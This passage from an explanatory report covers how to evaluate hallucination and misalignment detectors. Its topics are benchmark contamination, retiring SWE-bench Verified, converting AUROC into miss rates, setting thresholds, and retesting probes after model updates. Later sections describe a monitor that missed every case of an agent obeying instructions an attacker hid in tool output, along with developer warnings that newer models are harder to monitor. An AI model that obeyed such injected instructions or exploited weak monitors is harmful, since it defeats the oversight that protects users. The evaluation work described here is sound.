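In a **uniform drop**, every score falls by 2 to 4 points and the order stays the same. Recht and colleagues converted accuracy scores with $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns an AUROC of 0.5 into 0 and 0.96 into 1.75. After this conversion the drops are even more alike, with each detector losing about 15% of its converted score. The most likely explanation is that the fresh items are harder. Overfitting can't explain the whole pattern, because the controls, which nobody had tuned on the old set, fell too. More random labelling errors in the fresh set would also lower every score, so the organizer should relabel a sample from both sets. If the labels are equally good, the ranking can stand, but the old and new scores should go in separate tables.

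The controls and detectors A to E change by a point at most, which could be chance. The newest detectors, F, G and H, lose 2, 4 and 6 points respectively, which drops H from first place to third. Overfitting should produce this pattern.

But picking the best of 1,600 versions, as in the earlier example, would add at most about 1 point on 8,000 items at an AUROC of 0.95. H's 6-point drop suggests much heavier use of the test labels, such as training on them, or a weakness that the newest designs share. The submission log could help the organizer tell which. If H's team made 900 submissions and F's made 40, overfitting becomes more likely. If all three detectors read hidden states and the older ones don't, the organizer should check whether the language model changed between the two collections. In either case, the organizer should rank the detectors by their fresh scores and stop using the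 old set for feedback.

On the fresh items, all eight detectors fall to between 0.57 and 0.63, below the text-only control, while the controls' scores do not collapse. The detectors' old scores can't have come mainly from the cues that the controls use, because those cues still work on the fresh items. It is also unlikely that eight teams separately overfitted by 20 points or more.

A shared cause is more plausible. Copies of the old test items may have got into the training data that all the detectors used. Large detectors could memorize those items, while a rule based on length could not. Alternatively, the new run may have a fault, such as using hidden states from the wrong layer. The organizer should first rerun the detectors on the old items to see whether the old scores come back. If they do, the organizer should search the training data for test items and retrain the detectors without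 them. The organizer should suspend the leaderboard until the cause is clear.

If the text-only control had collapsed as well, the fresh items would probably lack a giveaway that the old ones contained.

### When to retire a test set

An audit can also show that a benchmark has failed. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public code projects. A model solves a problem if its change to the code passes hidden tests. OpenAI had created this version in 2024, with three experts reviewing each problem.

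OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision. The first is faulty problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4%. For instance, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The audit covered only hard problems, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

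The second reason is contamination. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Epoch AI also marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then found problems with it too. It retracted the recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include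 passes on broken ones, some of which have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass.

Organizers should audit a replacement before they recommend it. The audit should include items that detectors get right, because checking only failures misses labels that wrongly count a detector's answer as correct.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes criteria for retiring a benchmark fully or in part. For a hallucination leaderboard, partial retirement could mean removing one badly labelled task and recalculating every score without it. Full retirement would make sense if the plot shows a large drop among the newest methods, if the test labels have leaked, or if the top score is higher than random label errors would allow and a check of the items confirms a shared bias.

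A test set can also become saturated, meaning that the top scores are too close together to rank. Keeping the test set private may not prevent this. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found no robust link between private test sets and lower saturation. It names age as the strongest factor, but the evidence for that is limited. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. An organizer should therefore use the current scores and their standard errors, rather than the benchmark's age, to decide whether a test set is still useful.

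### Choices that involve a trade-off

Keeping a test set secret protects it from tuning, but also makes it harder for outsiders to criticize. Researchers could examine HaluEval's giveaways because its prompts and answers are public. If both had been secret, detectors could have kept earning high scores for recognizing ChatGPT's style. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that closed benchmarks make it harder to understand why a score changed and don't remove the incentive to publish selectively, as companies did on Chatbot Arena.

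An organizer can keep the test items hidden while publishing the prompts, the annotation instructions and a random sample of a few hundred labelled items that will never count towards a score. Outside auditors can inspect the full set under a confidentiality agreement. Once a set is retired, the organizer can publish all of it.

Users need a separate score for each task, because a pooled score can mislead, as it did on RAGTruth. But task scores also give developers more to adapt to, and they helped the attacks that Allouah and Duchi ran. In the worst tenth of attacks, averaged over four benchmarks, the largest gap between the published best score and the held-out one was at least 8.4 points with task scores and 4.1 with a single score. Allouah and Duchi also designed a version of the Ladder for several criteria. It releases an entry's task scores, with noise added, only if the entry clearly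 beats earlier ones under at least one weighting of the tasks. But this version can hide real improvements if the required margin is too large.

A simpler compromise is to calculate AUROC separately for each task, release only the average during development, and publish the task scores when the final set is opened. The organizer should fix the tasks and their weights in advance. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models on every possible set of four of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. The 70 sets produced six different winners, so a team that can choose its tasks after seeing its scores has a good chance of finding some that favour its method.

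Replacing test items regularly keeps them from being reused for long, but it makes progress harder to measure. The SHROOM organizers change the task itself with each edition. The 2024 edition covered definitions, translations and paraphrases in English, the 2025 edition covered answers to factual questions in 14 languages, and the 2026 edition covered text about images. This tests detectors on new problems, but the winning scores can't show whether detection has improved from one edition to the next.

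To keep scores comparable, an organizer can run several unchanged detectors and the controls on every new set. In the uniform-drop example, converted scores fell to 85% of their old values. A new detector that scores 0.92 on the new set has a converted score of 1.41. Dividing by 0.85 gives 1.65, which corresponds to about 0.95 on the old set. This adjustment works only if the unchanged detectors all lose about the same proportion. Those detectors also have to run on language models that the organizer can store, since a company can change or withdraw an online model.

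## Deciding whether a detector is good enough for a safety use

An operator can't tell from a leaderboard score how many harmful errors a detector will miss or how many false alarms it will raise. Both depend on the threshold the operator sets, and the share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare errors are. Anyone deciding whether to approve a detector as a safeguard needs these numbers from a test on the kind of output it will check.

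### From AUROC to missed errors

A simple model shows how much an AUROC leaves open. Suppose correct outputs get normally distributed scores, and wrong outputs get scores with the same spread but a higher mean. Then the false-positive rate (FPR) at the chosen threshold determines the share of errors that the detector catches:

$$\text{share caught} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})\right)$$

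With an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches $\Phi(2.90-2.33)$, or about 72%, of errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors. The detector flags 72 of them, misses 28, and also flags 99 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so only 42% of the outputs it flags are wrong.

The table repeats the calculation for other AUROCs, all at a false-positive rate of 1%.

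| AUROC | Errors caught | Real alarms if 1% of outputs are wrong | Real alarms if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 9% | 8% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 23% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 34% | 85% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 42% | 89% |

On a benchmark where half the items are wrong, 99% of the best detector's alarms would be real. A team that tests only on such a benchmark may be unprepared for the number of false alarms once the detector is in use.

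Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct outputs. In this model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches 95% of errors only if it also flags about 10% of correct outputs. At that threshold, if 1% of all outputs are wrong, one in 12 flagged outputs is wrong.

Real scores may not follow this model. Suppose 2% of correct outputs score higher than every wrong output, and the wrong outputs score higher than all the other correct ones. The AUROC is 0.98, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the detector catches none of the wrong outputs. If the scores were arranged more favourably, a detector with the same AUROC could catch 99% of them at the same false-positive rate.

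In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) measured the gap on monitors for other kinds of failure. A monitor that detects high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. Another, which predicts whether a model will refuse a request, had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72%. Gao set the thresholds cautiously, so the actual false-positive rates were only 0.7% and 2.4%. At those rates, the normal model predicts 48% and 57%, so it underestimated both monitors' detection rates.

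It would have greatly overestimated a third monitor, which predicts whether an AI agent will carry out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. This is partly because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts but set the threshold for cases of ten attempts each, so the threshold had to exceed the highest-scoring safe attempt in most cases. Even so, 38 misses rule out, with 95% confidence, a catch rate above about 8%.

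Choosing between detectors by AUROC can also favour the wrong one. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold set for 10% false alarms, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory result on test data that Gao had already seen, and a version aimed at 5% false alarms did worse than the original.

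### Running a local test

Detectors often do worse on unfamiliar data, as Dubanowska and colleagues found, so whoever approves a detector should ask for a test on outputs from the intended use. Before the test, the approver should write down which errors count as harmful, what miss rate is acceptable and how many false alarms the reviewers can handle.

The definition matters because a detector can be much worse at one kind of error than another. At a cut-off of 0.5, the larger-model probe that Subhnil and colleagues tested missed 47% of the wrong solutions in which the model could still have recovered at every point they checked, and 81% of those in which a single step had made recovery very unlikely. If the second kind does more harm, an average over both understates the risk.

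The definition should also fix the unit that an alarm interrupts. An agent may produce ten outputs in one task, and if the detector wrongly flags each with an independent probability of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The team then draws outputs at random from the intended use, with the same language model, instructions and kinds of user. If the product hasn't launched, a limited trial can supply the outputs. At least two people label each output without seeing the detector's score, as in the relabelling procedure described earlier. The team should keep failed and incomplete runs in the sample, because removing them could also remove the hardest cases.

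Setting the threshold requires labelled data separate from the test sample. A cautious choice is the highest score among $m$ correct outputs. If the outputs are independent, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that chance within 5%, the team needs 59 correct outputs for $\alpha = 5\%$ and 299 for $\alpha = 1\%$. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent tasks were available, so the procedure set no threshold. Gao points out that the resulting lack of false alarms was not a success. With more data, the team can allow a few correct outputs above the threshold and use Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are exact confidence limits for a proportion. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also recommends these bounds.

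These guarantees fail if the outputs used for calibration differ from those the detector checks in use. In the test with hidden instructions, thresholds set to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. Gao calculated that a rate like the 19% would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution.

The right threshold also depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are. *SIFT* (2026), which presents a detector of unfaithful reasoning, recommends a threshold of 0.4 for medicine, where misses are more harmful, and 0.6 for legal audits, where too many alerts tire the reviewers. But according to the paper, the detector flags reasoning that scores below the threshold, so 0.4 flags less than 0.6 and the two values should be swapped. Running a few known errors through the finished system would expose a mistake like this.

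After setting the threshold, the team freezes it along with the detector's code and the language model, then runs the test once. The result should include the miss rate and false-positive rate, each with a confidence interval.

The interval has to allow for related errors, such as several from one user or several in answers to one problem. A standard solution is to repeatedly draw whole users or problems at random with replacement, recompute the miss rate each time, and use the range that covers 95% of the results as the interval. Subhnil and colleagues resample problems this way, and Gao resamples tasks or groups of tasks.

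Resampling doesn't work if the detector missed nothing, because every new sample also contains no misses and the interval has zero width. The team can instead use the earlier formula for groups to calculate an effective number of errors. For 60 errors in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within a group, the effective number is 27. Catching all 60 then shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 10%.

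The report should also break down the results by type of task. In the test with hidden instructions, a text-based monitor wrongly flagged 2.7% of cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

### How many outputs to label

Suppose the approver wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the detector would catch all of $n$ independent errors with probability $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. The test therefore needs 59 errors, and the detector must catch them all. If 1% of outputs are wrong, reviewers must check about 5,900 random outputs on average to find 59 errors, or about 7,200 for a 95% chance of finding that many. If three people each spend five minutes on every output, checking 5,900 outputs takes 1,475 person-hours.

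Allowing some misses increases the cost:

| Misses allowed | Errors needed | Random outputs if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 93 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 124 | 12,400 |
| 3 | 153 | 15,300 |

The smallest test, which requires a detector to catch all 59 errors, rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of passing. That chance rises to 63% if the test uses 153 errors and allows three misses. The team has to choose the number of errors and allowed misses in advance, because adding outputs after a failure gives the detector extra chances to pass by luck.

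### Targeted sampling

A team can label fewer outputs by looking for errors where they are more common. But it can't label only the outputs that the detector flags, because the errors the detector misses are all in unflagged outputs. These errors are also the hardest to find by random sampling. In the earlier example, where the detector catches 95% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs, only about one unflagged output in 1,800 is wrong.

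A different search method, such as user complaints or a second detector that works on another principle, can help more. Suppose 100,000 outputs contain 1,000 errors, and the search picks out 5,000 outputs that contain 500 of them. One in ten of these is wrong, so labelling 590 should turn up about 59 errors, whereas a random sample of all the outputs would need about 5,900 labels to find as many. But the search may find the obvious errors, which the detector also catches easily, and then the measured miss rate will be too low.

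To correct this bias, the team also labels a random sample of the remaining outputs and weights each error by the number of outputs it represents. Suppose it labels 590 of the 5,000 outputs and 1,000 of the other 95,000. An error in the first group counts 8.5 times and one in the second group 95 times. If the detector misses one of 59 errors in the first group and two of five in the second, the unweighted miss rate is 3 out of 64, or 4.7%. The weighted rate is

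$$\frac{1 \times 8.5 + 2 \times 95}{59 \times 8.5 + 5 \times 95} \approx 20\%$$

A detector that seemed to meet the 5% target now appears to have a miss rate four times that high. This estimate depends mostly on five errors, so it is very uncertain, and making it precise would require many more labels from the larger group. Targeted sampling is most useful for rejecting a detector with few labels, because a high miss rate on easy errors is enough to rule it out. Approving a detector requires evidence about the errors that targeted sampling doesn't find.

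Writing errors on purpose is cheaper still, but as with HaluEval, the wording may give them away.

### Testing again after a model update

A threshold can stop working when the language model changes, even if the detector stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model whose hidden states the probes used as input. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, because an update can shift all the scores and leave their order almost intact.

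The damage varied widely. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first phase but in only two of the nine in the second. The phases differed in both the type of update and the prompt format, so Shire and Kim can't say which mattered.

They also tested ways to notice the problem without new labels. In a larger set of first-phase comparisons that included other layers, a rule based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. An estimate of the new rate, calculated from the scores of stored harmless prompts, flagged 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest. Setting a new threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

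This repair works less well for hallucinations because an updated model writes new answers and may make new kinds of mistake, whereas a harmless prompt stays harmless whichever model receives it. Stored correct answers can still show that the detector's scores have shifted. With 1,000 of them and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, a rise to 15% would be obvious, but a rise to 2% might not be. Checking whether the detector still catches errors requires a new labelled sample from the updated model.

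*SIFT* advises operators to retrain detectors every quarter on recent data. A retrained detector gives different scores, so it needs a new threshold and a new test.

### What developers say about monitors in use

AI developers already run related tools, mostly to catch misuse or misaligned behaviour rather than factual errors. Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activations, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Reading their text may therefore reveal less.

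OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

Layers can reduce false alarms, but they don't always reduce misses. If a second layer checks only what the first flagged, it can't recover anything the first missed. A first layer that misses 5% of errors and a second that misses 10% of those it receives will together miss 14.5%. A detector in the first layer therefore needs a low miss rate but can have more false alarms. If each layer checks every output, a weaker detector can still help if it catches errors the others miss.

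Developers are cautious even about methods that work now. OpenAI calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a practical safeguard today, as long as that reasoning stays informative and readable. But GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. If that trend continues, OpenAI expects "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour with its current systems, according to a warning quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

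Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes are a useful complement to text-based classifiers for detecting cyber misuse. According to Shire and Kim, this work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The paper also reports that changes in the data remain a difficult problem and that large error bars make it hard to recommend one probe design.

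The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits "are poorly understood". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. An approval should therefore name the model version it covers and expire when that version changes.
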